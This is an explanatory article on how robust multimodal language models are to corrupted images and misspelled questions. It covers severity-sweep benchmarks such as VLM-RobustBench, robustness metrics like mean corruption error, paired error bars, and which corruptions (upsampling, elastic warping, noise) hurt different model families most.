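# Robustness of multimodal language models to corrupted images and altered text

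## What does it mean to corrupt a multimodal model's input?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text. It can answer questions about a photograph, a chart or a medical scan. Papers also call it a VLM, LVLM, LMM or MLLM. Developers mostly report its ability as accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The images in those benchmarks tend to be sharp and the questions properly spelled. A user may instead send a blurry phone picture taken in bad light with a hurried, misspelled question, and research on robustness measures how much accuracy a model loses on inputs like that.

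Researchers usually test robustness by deliberately damaging a benchmark's inputs. A perturbation is any controlled change to a model's input image or text. A corruption is a perturbation that imitates ordinary damage, such as blur, noise or typing errors. Most corruptions come in numbered steps of strength, called severity levels. A severity sweep repeats one benchmark at each level of each perturbation. Most published sweeps test open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest commercial systems.

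### From pixels and letters to an answer

*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the common design, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, a projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses, and the language model produces the answer. Suppose the picture shows a doctor in a hospital corridor with a clipboard in her hand. The question is "What is the doctor holding?", the options are (A) a phone, (B) a clipboard, (C) a cup and (D) a syringe, and the prompt asks for one letter.

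Google's open-weight Gemma 3 is a convenient example because its image size is fixed. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides the figures used here. The image enters at 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Because the encoder is a transformer, each patch's vector also carries information from the others. Averaging then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection brings the remaining 256 vectors to the language model's width, producing the visual tokens. Each token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a clipboard 100 pixels high and 70 wide typically falls across six of them.

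A tokenizer cuts the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own learned vector. The language model receives the image and text vectors in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, where patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". From the whole sequence, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The answer counts as correct if B has the highest probability.

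A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Evaluators may blur an image at its original size, before the model rescales it, so the same blur can be much stronger or weaker in the image the model receives. The strongest Gaussian blur in *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) has a radius of 2.5 pixels. Gemma 3's rescaling would shrink that radius to about 0.6 pixels on an image 3,584 pixels wide and enlarge it to 5 pixels on one 448 pixels wide.

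A wide enough blur smears the clipboard's edge into the white coat behind it, which shifts the patch vectors there. Averaging and projection carry that shift into the visual tokens. The language model still receives 256 of them, with no label marking which come from damaged regions. About half a dozen now resemble a clipboard less and perhaps a phone more. The probability of B falls and that of A rises, but the answer changes only if another option overtakes B.

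A misspelling affects the text branch. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenizers, gives the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". GPT-4o's tokenizer stores "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". The language model then receives two or three vectors for tokens that seldom occur together instead of one familiar vector, and the rest of the question shifts by one or two positions. The image encoder in this design never receives the question, so its vectors for the picture don't change.

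In *TokSuite*, English typing errors of this sort reduced the accuracy of small text-only models by an average of 15% relative to clean text. Those models had no instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 language models correctly spelled text split into single characters. The versions with only pretraining produced incoherent output, while the ability to handle such text appeared with instruction tuning. Most of the multimodal models in severity sweeps are instruction-tuned, so the *TokSuite* figure likely overstates the loss for them, although *Broken Tokens?* tested unusual splits rather than spelling mistakes.

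Some models process images differently from Gemma 3. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, built Qwen3-VL so that a small network merges each block of 2 by 2 visual features into one token. Features from three levels of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model, so damage to fine detail can reach it by a second route. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder. Instead, a single matrix multiplication projects raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model. Explanations that attribute fragility to the vision encoder would need to be revised for such a model.

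### Keeping the right answer right

In a severity sweep, researchers score a model's answers to increasingly corrupted questions against the original answer key, so the comparison makes sense only if the original answer is still correct after the corruption. A mild blur leaves it correct, but mirroring the image can make it wrong. For example, if the question asks which hand a doctor is holding a clipboard in, mirroring changes the answer from left to right.

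Saxena and colleagues kept the text prompts and answer formats the same across all conditions, including flips and colour inversion. They averaged results over nine instruction-following models of 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. On MMBench, a benchmark of general visual questions, a horizontal flip lowered scores by 6.9 percentage points, a vertical flip by 10.3 and colour inversion by 10.1. They take the vertical-flip result as a sign that the models have strong expectations about orientation, and they may well be right. But a model that correctly names the colour in an inverted picture is also marked wrong, so part of these drops must come from an answer key that no longer fits the altered images. How large a part depends on how many of the 869 test questions ask about colour, side or position.

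Text edits carry the same risk. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used a separate language model to score how close each altered sentence stayed to the original in meaning. If the score was too low, they redid the edit up to 100 times and discarded the sentence if every attempt failed. But an edit can stay close to the original meaning and still change it. One of their printed examples turns "an orange metal bowl strainer" into "an old orange metal bowl strainer", which adds a claim the picture may not support.

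With heavy enough blur, nobody could tell the clipboard in the corridor photograph from a tray. The only sensible reply would be that the picture does not show the answer, but B is still the only answer marked correct. From that point on, the lost accuracy partly measures missing information rather than a weakness in the model. Guessing also scores better than declining to answer, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and a refusal is always marked wrong. Models can do much better than chance from the wording alone. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the images and about 42% when Saxena and colleagues removed them. A correct answer at a high severity level is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

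Researchers have tried several ways to handle corruption that removes what a model needs to answer correctly. The simplest is to leave out the worst images. *SwordBench* (2026), which studies how vision models represent images, drops the top severity level of the benchmark ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object to be classified. *Semantic Flip* (2026), a paper on questions about video, uses software to erase the object in question from the footage and changes the correct answer to "abstain".

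Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, offered an explicit "cannot answer" option on medical questions while degrading each picture step by step to solid black. Models differed widely in how often they chose this option even on undamaged retinal photographs. The general-purpose model Ovis chose it for all 2,930 images, LLaVA-Med never chose it, and Google's MedGemma chose it for 2.9%. Because Ovis refused every undamaged image, its refusal on a blurred one would not be evidence that it had responded to the blur.

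Enough damage can also remove the information a model needs from an image. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) increases the damage until a model stops recognising a subject that it recognised in the clean image. This helps separate errors of perception from missing knowledge. But the level at which one model fails may not be the level at which the information is gone, a caution that Hao and Floresca also attach to their own threshold. Finding the level at which the information is gone requires people to look at the same damaged images.

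### Corruption, attack and misleading content

Distribution shift is the general term for a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Qiu and colleagues write it as a difference between $p_{tr}(x \mid y)$ and $p_{te}(x \mid y)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct answer, and the subscripts stand for training and test. Among inputs that share the same correct answer, those in use look different from those in training. Blur and typing errors are artificial shifts, which are popular because an evaluator can define them exactly and apply them to any benchmark. Shifts can also occur without any damage to the input, as with sketches of familiar objects or objects seen from odd angles.

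Blur may not be much of a shift for a current model. Qwen trained Qwen3-VL on about 2.2 trillion tokens, many of them from the web, and this data must have included plenty of blurred photographs. The team also had a model rewrite web captions to make them more fluent, which presumably removed typing errors. So a severity level sets how much an evaluator changes the input, but doesn't measure how far the result is from what the model saw in training.

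Corruption also differs from attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast in two expressions. For a model $f$, robustness to corruption is an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big],$$

the accuracy one would expect over a collection $C$ of ordinary corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Robustness to attack is a minimum,

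$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y),$$

the accuracy left after the most harmful change $\delta$ that fits within a small budget $b$. An attacker searches for that change with a particular model as the target, and the result can be invisible to a person. A corruption ignores the model, so every model in a sweep can face the same damaged pictures. The average has a weakness of its own: nobody knows the real frequencies, and benchmarks generally give each corruption equal weight, although compression is surely more common than frosted glass.

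A good score against attacks does not guarantee a good score on common corruptions, or the reverse, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the two as separate evaluations. They are still related. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested an image classifier trained with a defence that attackers had already broken, and its predictions still changed 41% less often under ordinary small perturbations.

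Misleading content is different again because the picture is sharp and the spelling correct. Examples are a sign reading "PHONE" taped to the clipboard, or a question about the colour of the doctor's phone when she has none. An error here means that the model followed the wrong evidence, whereas under blur the evidence was merely weak. The distinction is not always clear, since Saxena and colleagues count text overlays and watermarks among their corruptions. That is reasonable as long as the added words have no bearing on the question.

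### ImageNet-C and its move to multimodal models

By 2000, speech researchers were testing recognisers on noisy recordings. Similar studies of images followed in the 2010s, including one that made Google's Cloud Vision service fail by adding simple impulse noise, but each study chose its own corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set so that researchers could not change the test or report only selected results. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of their work, already applied fifteen corruption types at five severity levels to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard test in which a classifier assigns each picture one of 1,000 labels. The resulting 75 corrupted versions of the validation set make up ImageNet-C.

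| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the graininess of light itself; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus; a textured window; a moving camera; a camera rushing towards its subject |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall; ice on the lens; fog; changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions; stretched image regions; an enlarged low-resolution picture; lossy compression |

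The levels range from "negligible to pulverizing", in the words of Hendrycks and Dietterich. They asked researchers not to train on the fifteen corruptions, since a model can learn to handle a particular kind of damage without becoming robust in general, and supplied four other types for use during development. Their main finding, which shaped later work, was that progress on clean images had brought almost no progress in resisting corruption. Between AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, and the later ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the extra error that corruption added did not shrink. For ResNet-50, it averaged 105% of AlexNet's. A larger network of a newer design, ResNeXt-101, did bring the figure down to 80.1%.

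Qiu and colleagues applied the method to models that combine images and text. They took most of their 17 image perturbations from ImageNet-C, kept its five severity levels, and added 16 kinds of text edit. Few of their twelve models were conversational, and the tasks were mainly matching, captioning and generating images. Saxena and colleagues tested recent chat models on multiple-choice questions, using 42 corruptions at three levels each and seven on-off changes, for a total of 133 conditions. They reused ImageNet-C's corruption types but set new strengths, so "high" in *VLM-RobustBench* and level 5 in ImageNet-C are different amounts of damage. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) adapts ImageNet-C's fifteen corruption types to another protocol.

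An ImageNet classifier has to name one labelled object, with no question to give it hints, while a multimodal benchmark can ask about anything in the image. A blurred photograph of a doctor may still show that the scene is indoors, but make the clipboard hard to identify and the name on the doctor's badge unreadable. A single severity level therefore removes different amounts of evidence for different questions.

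This casts doubt on the assumption that a higher level is harder. The levels were never comparable across different corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by AlexNet's because fog hides more than a change in brightness, and in *SwordBench* Gaussian noise visibly hurts the image-text model CLIP from level 3 but shot noise only from level 4. The assumption looks safer within one corruption, since a wider blur leaves less detail in the picture. But accuracy also depends on how a particular model rescales, cuts up and encodes the remaining detail.

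## How is a severity sweep built and scored?

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, is a good example of a severity sweep because its design is simple and the March 2026 preprint lists almost every setting. The preprint tests 11 models, and the version published at ICML 2026 tests 15 from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The headline numbers are the same in both versions. Mild glass blur lowers MMBench scores by about 8 points, and the largest drop is 34 points. The preprint contains the detailed scores for individual models, which cover only open-weight models.

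### One benchmark, run 135 times

The sweep uses two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMBench and the harder MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro questions have ten options each and cover 30 academic subjects, and many require specialist knowledge as well as sight. Saxena and colleagues ran each model on each benchmark 135 times, once for each of the 133 corrupted settings, once with clean images, and once with no images. The full benchmarks would have required about 943,000 answers from each model, so the team sampled a fifth of each benchmark (869 of 4,329 MMBench questions and 532 of 2,658 MMMU-Pro questions), keeping the mix of categories the same.

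The model is prompted to reply with only the letter of the correct option. Software then extracts a letter from the reply and marks the answer correct if it matches the key. A reply that described the picture correctly but gave no usable letter would score zero.

Many corruptions have a random part, such as the noise pattern or the position of a black rectangle. Fixed seeds make these repeatable. Question number $i$ gets the seed $(1234 \times 1000003 + i) \bmod 2^{32}$, so the noise varies from picture to picture but is the same for every model. The nine instruction-following models in the main comparison also decode deterministically, so a rerun should give the same answers.

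The other two of the 11 models are "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out their reasoning before answering and choose each token partly at random. Saxena and colleagues leave them out of the main averages.

### What the levels set

Each level is a number passed to an image-processing routine. These are the levels for eight of the 42 graded corruptions:

| Corruption | What the number sets | Low | Mid | High |
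|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality setting | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Rotation | Degrees | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation, on normalised pixel values | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Darkening | Brightness factor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss of colour | Saturation factor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Downsampling | Scale factor | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Upsampling | Scale factor | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
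| Text overlay | Font size in pixels | 24 | 48 | 72 |

These numbers have no common unit, so they do not determine whether a 30-degree rotation does more damage than a JPEG quality of 20. Saxena and colleagues ordered the levels of each corruption by how damaged the pictures look.

This matters for their best-known claim, that low-severity damage of one kind can reduce accuracy more than high-severity damage of another. The claim is true of these schedules, and it is a fair warning against judging damage by eye. But the designers chose what counts as "low" and "high". If they had set the top level of JPEG compression at a quality of 2, compression would probably look much more harmful.

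The spacing of severity levels within one corruption is arbitrary too. Going from low to mid saturation removes 40% of the original colour, while going from mid to high removes only the last 10%. A severity curve may therefore flatten at the top just because the last step is small. The effect of any setting in pixels, such as a blur radius, also depends on the size of the picture, whereas a scale factor changes all pictures in the same proportion.

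### From accuracy to a robustness score

Most robustness scores combine a model's accuracy on clean images, on corrupted images and with no image. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 90.2% on clean MMBench, 60.0% under the strongest upsampling and 42.0% without the image. The table shows various robustness scores calculated from these accuracies.

| Score | How to compute it | Question it answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, upsampling |
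|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy | How many more questions in 100 go wrong? | 30.2 points |
| Relative drop | Drop divided by clean accuracy | What share of its accuracy does the model lose? | 33.5% |
| Visual gain | Clean accuracy minus no-image accuracy | How much does the image help? | 48.2 points |
| Relative corruption error | Drop divided by visual gain | How much of that help does the corruption remove? | 62.7% |
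| Worst-case drop | Largest drop in the whole sweep | How bad does it get? | 30.2 points |
| Corruption error | Errors summed over all levels, divided by a reference model's | Does the model make fewer mistakes than the reference? | 80.5% |

The relative drop, which some papers call MMI or PDR, can be used to compare strong and weak models, but it divides by clean accuracy, which includes answers the model could have given without the image. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 42% from the wording alone, and upsampling can hardly reduce that. Relative corruption error removes that part from the denominator, so the same 30.2-point drop comes to nearly two-thirds of what the image contributed.

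Relative drop and relative corruption error differ more on MMMU-Pro, where images help much less. Averaged over the nine models, visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B scores 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with the images and 24.4% without them, a gain of 7.1 points. Its largest drop is 7.4 points, much smaller than the earlier 30.2. This is a relative drop of 23.5%, but a relative corruption error of $7.4 / 7.1$, or 104%. An error above 100% means the model does worse with the corrupted image than with no image. That could happen if the corrupted image suggests wrong answers, and Saxena and colleagues refer to "truly adversarial corruptions".

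A full sweep produces 133 accuracy drops per model, and several published scores summarize them. The worst-case drop is the largest of the 133. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. For InternVL3.5-4B on MMBench, that is 13 of 133, or 9.8%. Because the threshold depends on clean accuracy, a severe failure takes a drop of 9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench but only a little over 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro. Two other scores use only the low severity level. One is the largest drop at that level, and the other is the share of the 42 corruptions that lower accuracy by at most one point.

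### Mean corruption error mostly tracks clean accuracy

The corruption error is the score that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced with ImageNet-C, using AlexNet as the reference model to make up for the missing common unit. For a corruption $c$ with levels $s$,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_s E_{s,c}^{\text{reference}}},$$

where $E$ is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. The mean corruption error, mCE, averages this over all corruption types. Lower is better, and 100% means a tie with the reference. Saxena and colleagues use whichever model has the lowest clean accuracy as the reference, which is Gemma 3 12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro.

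For upsampling on MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rates at the three levels are 11.6%, 24.0% and 40.0%, which sum to 75.6. Gemma 3's are 17.2%, 29.9% and 46.8%, which sum to 93.9. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 80.5%.

Qwen3-VL-8B scores as a fifth more robust to upsampling than Gemma 3, mostly because it made fewer errors on the clean images. Gemma 3's error rate on those images was 4.9 points higher, which over three severity levels accounts for 14.7 of the 18.3 points between the two models' error sums.

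Across the whole sweep, too, most of the 133 settings reduce accuracy so little that clean errors dominate the sums. Dividing each model's clean error rate by Gemma 3's, with the corrupted images ignored, therefore gives a figure close to the published mCE. The result is 63% for Qwen3-VL-30B, against a published 62.9%, and 79% for Molmo2-8B, against 78.2%. The largest gap among the nine models is InternVL3.5-8B's, at 74% against 81.2%. mCE is a sensible score for someone who wants the fewest mistakes on corrupted images, but it doesn't measure well how much the corruption hurts a model.

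Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this problem and offered a second score, which subtracts the clean error from every term:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{model}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{model}}\big)}{\sum_s \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{reference}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{reference}}\big)}.$$

Under this formula, Qwen3-VL-8B's 80.5% for upsampling becomes 93%. The 105% reported for ResNet-50, relative to AlexNet's extra error, is a score of this kind. ResNet-50's mCE was only 76.7%, so the two scores already conflicted in 2019. The term "relative corruption error" can mislead anyone comparing papers because its definition varies. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the reference model's losses, whereas Saxena and colleagues divide a model's drop by its own visual gain.

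The averages also weight the settings differently. mCE weights each of the 49 corruption types equally, so the seven on-off changes make up 14% of the average. The mean relative corruption error weights each of the 133 settings equally, so these changes make up only 5%. On-off changes such as flips and colour inversion are among the more harmful on MMBench, and mCE penalises a model more for handling them poorly.

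### How much of a drop is chance?

Saxena and colleagues report their drops without error bars, which is normal for the field. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing language-model evaluations, describes most published scores as noisy estimates that researchers present as exact measurements.

The statistical error in a measured accuracy drop depends on how many answers change. A harmful flip is an answer that goes from right to wrong when the image is corrupted, and a helpful flip goes from wrong to right. The drop is the harmful flip rate minus the helpful flip rate. Under the strongest upsampling, 32.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's MMBench answers flip harmfully and accuracy drops 30.2 points, so about 2.2% must flip helpfully. Another table in the preprint gives a harmful flip rate of 36.3% for the same case, which is close to the result of dividing by only the questions the model answered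 correctly before corruption, rather than by all questions. The denominator also needs checking when flip rates come from different papers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models by taking the difference between their scores on each question and then computing the standard error of those differences. The method works just as well for one model on clean and corrupted images. Each question contributes $+1$ for a harmful flip, $-1$ for a helpful one and 0 if the score stays the same. With harmful flips at rate $h$ and helpful flips at rate $g$, the average is $\Delta = h - g$, the drop. The average of the squares is $h + g$, since both kinds of flip square to 1. The variance is therefore $h + g - \Delta^2$, and over $n$ questions the standard error of the drop is

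$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{h + g - \Delta^2}{n}}.$$

For the upsampling example, this gives 1.7 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 27 to 34. The drop is large enough to be clear without a statistical test.

Mild corruption is another matter. On MMMU-Pro, the low level produces 2.16% harmful and 1.74% helpful flips on average, a drop of 0.4 points. With 532 questions, the standard error for one model under one such corruption is about 0.9 points, twice the size of the drop. The true error is probably a bit larger, because the published scores do not fit 532 questions. No whole number of correct answers out of 532 comes to 31.5%, for instance. All nine clean scores fit 324 questions, perhaps because the scoring left some out, and that raises the standard error to 1.1 points. (The MMBench scores fit 853 questions instead of 869, which makes almost no difference.)

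Even so, the paired calculation gives a much smaller error than treating the clean and corrupted runs as two separate exams, which would give an error of about 3.8 points on 324 questions at the models' average clean accuracy of 36%. Pairing helps this much because a model gives the same answer to most questions before and after mild damage. Two different models agree less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about as large as the ordinary error of one model's score, which would be 2.7 points here.

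Fixed seeds don't remove this uncertainty, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions people might ask, and a different 324 questions would give different results. Saxena and colleagues argue that, since corruption and decoding are repeatable, irregular severity curves "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance". That is true for the questions and noise patterns they tested, but may not hold for others. Wang gives the example of two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second is not reliably better, even if both models would repeat every answer exactly.

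The Thinking models have another source of noise because they may answer the same question differently on another run. Wang finds that, at the usual sampling temperatures, this noise tends to exceed the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces it. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half.

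All 133 settings use the same questions, so treating the answers as independent would make their average look far too precise. Miller instead treats related answers as a cluster when calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error. In a sweep, a cluster would be all the answers to one question or, where several questions share a picture, all the answers about that picture.

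### Small numbers behind striking scores

Qwen3-VL-4B's relative corruption error of 104% is above 100% because of a single question out of 324. Its score drops by 24 questions (7.4 points), and its visual gain is 23 questions (7.1 points). Saxena and colleagues note that visual gain exceeds 7 points for every model and benchmark, so the ratio can always be calculated, but it isn't always informative. Even if removing the images had produced no helpful flips, the standard error of this model's visual gain would be 1.4 points. We can therefore conclude only that the corruption is about as bad as having no image.

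The same model has a mean relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, and 74% of the settings raised its accuracy. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the model hardly relies on the images. They may be right, but a clean score that was low by chance could also explain the result, because every drop is measured from that one score. If it were two questions too low, all 133 drops would shrink by 0.6 points, which is more than the average gain of about 0.5 points.

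Worst-case drops have the opposite bias, because the largest of 133 measured drops is likely to be one that noise has inflated. If no corruption had any real effect and the settings were independent, a standard error of 1.1 points would still produce a worst-case drop of almost 3 points. This bias is unimportant on MMBench, where the strongest upsampling is the worst setting for all nine models and lowers each one's score by at least 26 points. On MMMU-Pro, where the worst-case drops run from 5.6 to 14.5 points, the bias could account for a good part of the smaller ones.

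### The same models, ranked differently

These are the MMMU-Pro results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | No image (%) | Worst-case drop (points) | Mean relative corruption error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.0 | 26.9 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.7 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.4 | −6.8 | 98.9 |
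| Molmo2-8B | 31.2 | 23.8 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 100 (reference) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.0 | 22.2 | 9.9 | 24.2 | 101.1 |

Qwen3-VL-30B is the second most robust of the nine models by mCE but the least robust by worst-case drop. Qwen3-VL-4B ranks first by mean relative corruption error and sixth by mCE. Only Gemma 3 does badly on both averages.

The no-image column explains most of the disagreement over Qwen3-VL-30B. The model scores almost the same as Molmo2-8B without images but 9.5 points higher with clean images, so its accuracy can fall further. It falls to 26.2% in its worst setting, and Molmo2-8B falls to 25.6% in its own. Qwen3-VL-30B would therefore be at least as good a choice for poor images, even though its worst-case drop is more than twice as large. A small drop is a good sign only if the model was benefiting from the image, so drops should be reported alongside clean and no-image accuracies.

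## Which image corruptions do the most damage?

In VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues found that two spatial corruptions (changes that move or resample pixels) did the most damage on MMBench. At the strongest level, upsampling lowered the nine instruction-following models' scores by 26 to 34 points, and elastic warping lowered them by 23 to 29. Photometric corruptions, which change pixel values but not their positions, mostly did less damage. The table gives each model family's average drop at the strongest level, in percentage points. Gemma 3 12B is the only Gemma model.

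| Corruption | What it does to the pixels | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | Enlarges the picture sixfold | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Elastic warping | Pushes small regions in random directions | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 |
| Zoom blur | Averages the picture with slightly enlarged copies | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Solarisation | Inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold | 9.0 | 12.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
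| Pixelation | Replaces blocks of pixels with single colours | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Shot noise | Adds grain that imitates low light | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Downsampling | Shrinks width and height to 15% | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Glass blur | Swaps pixels with near neighbours and blurs slightly | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail within small blocks | 0.3 | 0.6 | at most 1.0 | at most 4.3 |

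The limits for JPEG are harmful flip rates, which a drop cannot exceed.

Vertical flips and colour inversion, which have no severity levels, each cause a loss of about 10 points, which puts them near the middle of this list. Part of that loss comes from answer keys that no longer fit the pictures. The two kinds of corruption don't divide cleanly by harm, because inversion and solarisation are photometric and some spatial changes are fairly harmless. A 30-degree rotation, for example, moves nearly every pixel but is not among the five most harmful strong corruptions on MMBench for any of the nine models.

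Saxena and colleagues illustrate their argument with darkening. Reducing brightness to a tenth lowers scores by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest glass blur lowers them by 8.1. (Unusually, glass blur does the most harm at its mildest level.) The contrast is probably real, but the darkening figure is doubtful. Another table in the preprint lists a 4.0-point drop for the Qwen3-VL family, but a third table implies that only 3.1% of its answers changed from right to wrong, which would make a drop that large impossible.

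### What does "upsampling" do?

Oddly, the most harmful corruption is enlarging a picture by interpolation, which adds new pixels between the old ones and removes nothing. The preprint gives only the scale factors and the word "interpolation", so it is unclear what happens to the enlarged picture afterwards.

Gemma 3 rescales every picture to 896 by 896 pixels. If the evaluators had only enlarged the pictures, rescaling would have shrunk them again, and the model would have received nearly the same pixels as in the clean run. But it lost 32.1 points, so the evaluators' operation must remove something from the pictures.

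Judging from the scores, the software probably enlarges each picture and then crops it to its original dimensions. At a factor of 6, the crop would keep one thirty-sixth of the picture's area, and a clipboard in a doctor's hand would often fall outside it. The software might instead shrink each picture to a sixth of its size and then enlarge it again, but that would resemble the strongest pixelation or downsampling, which lowered Gemma 3's score by only 11.4 and 8.8 points. The evaluation toolkit that Saxena and colleagues promise to release should show which method the software uses.

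If the inference is right, the largest drop in the benchmark is mostly due to missing evidence. That would weaken the preprint's main conclusion, that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Saxena and colleagues classify a drop of more than 10 points as catastrophic and attribute 65.5% of such cases on MMBench (38 of 58) to spatial and resampling corruptions. Upsampling at its two higher levels accounts for 18 of those 38, and without it the share falls to 20 of 40. Counting flips and glass blur, which their category leaves out, would raise the share again, but the cases outside the category also include four of strong shot noise and five of solarisation.

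### Noise separates the model families

Upsampling and elastic warping lower scores by about the same amount in all four families. Shot noise lowers the scores of Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 by more than twice as much as those of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, and pixelation produces a similar but smaller gap. Using a larger model does not reliably help. The three InternVL3.5 models lose between about 11 and 14 points under strong shot noise, and the 8-billion-parameter version loses the most.

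These differences help to separate fragile models from unreadable pictures. Qwen3-VL loses only 5 points to shot noise, so the noisy pictures must still contain most of the answers. The further 7 or 8 points that Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 lose are therefore a weakness of those models. Elastic warping doesn't allow this comparison because no model family does well on it. Perhaps all four share a weakness, or perhaps the strongest warping destroys the details needed to answer the questions. Saxena and colleagues report a warping strength of 180 but not how much the software smooths the random displacements, which in the usual method also affects how far each pixel moves.

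### Smaller drops on MMMU-Pro

The same corruptions lower scores by far fewer points on MMMU-Pro, mainly because the models gain less from its images (11.9 points on average, against 46.7 on MMBench). The next table therefore gives each drop in points and as a share of visual gain, averaged over the nine models.

| Corruption | MMBench drop | Share of visual gain | MMMU-Pro drop | Share of visual gain |
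|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest upsampling | 30.7 | 66% | 8.7 | 73% |
| Strongest elastic warping | 25.3 | 54% | 8.6 | 73% |
| Strongest zoom blur | 11.7 | 25% | 9.0 | 78% |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 22% | 4.2 | 35% |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 22% | 1.4 | 12% |

Visual gain accounts for nearly all of the difference between the benchmarks for upsampling, but it explains less of it for zoom blur, which removes 25% of the images' benefit on MMBench and 78% on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro shares are rough because they rest on a few hundred questions and a small denominator, so the order of the top three there is not meaningful, but the zoom blur gap is too large to dismiss. Many MMMU-Pro questions depend on diagrams, and zoom blur smears thin lines and small labels, especially away from the centre. That can't fully explain the gap, though, because art questions lost more on average than those in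 any other subject.

Saxena and colleagues conclude from image flips that spatial changes harm perception far more than reasoning. This is true of the points lost, but a vertical flip removes a larger share of what the images contribute on MMMU-Pro, the benchmark they use for reasoning, than it does on perception tasks.

### MLLM-IC puts blur and compression first

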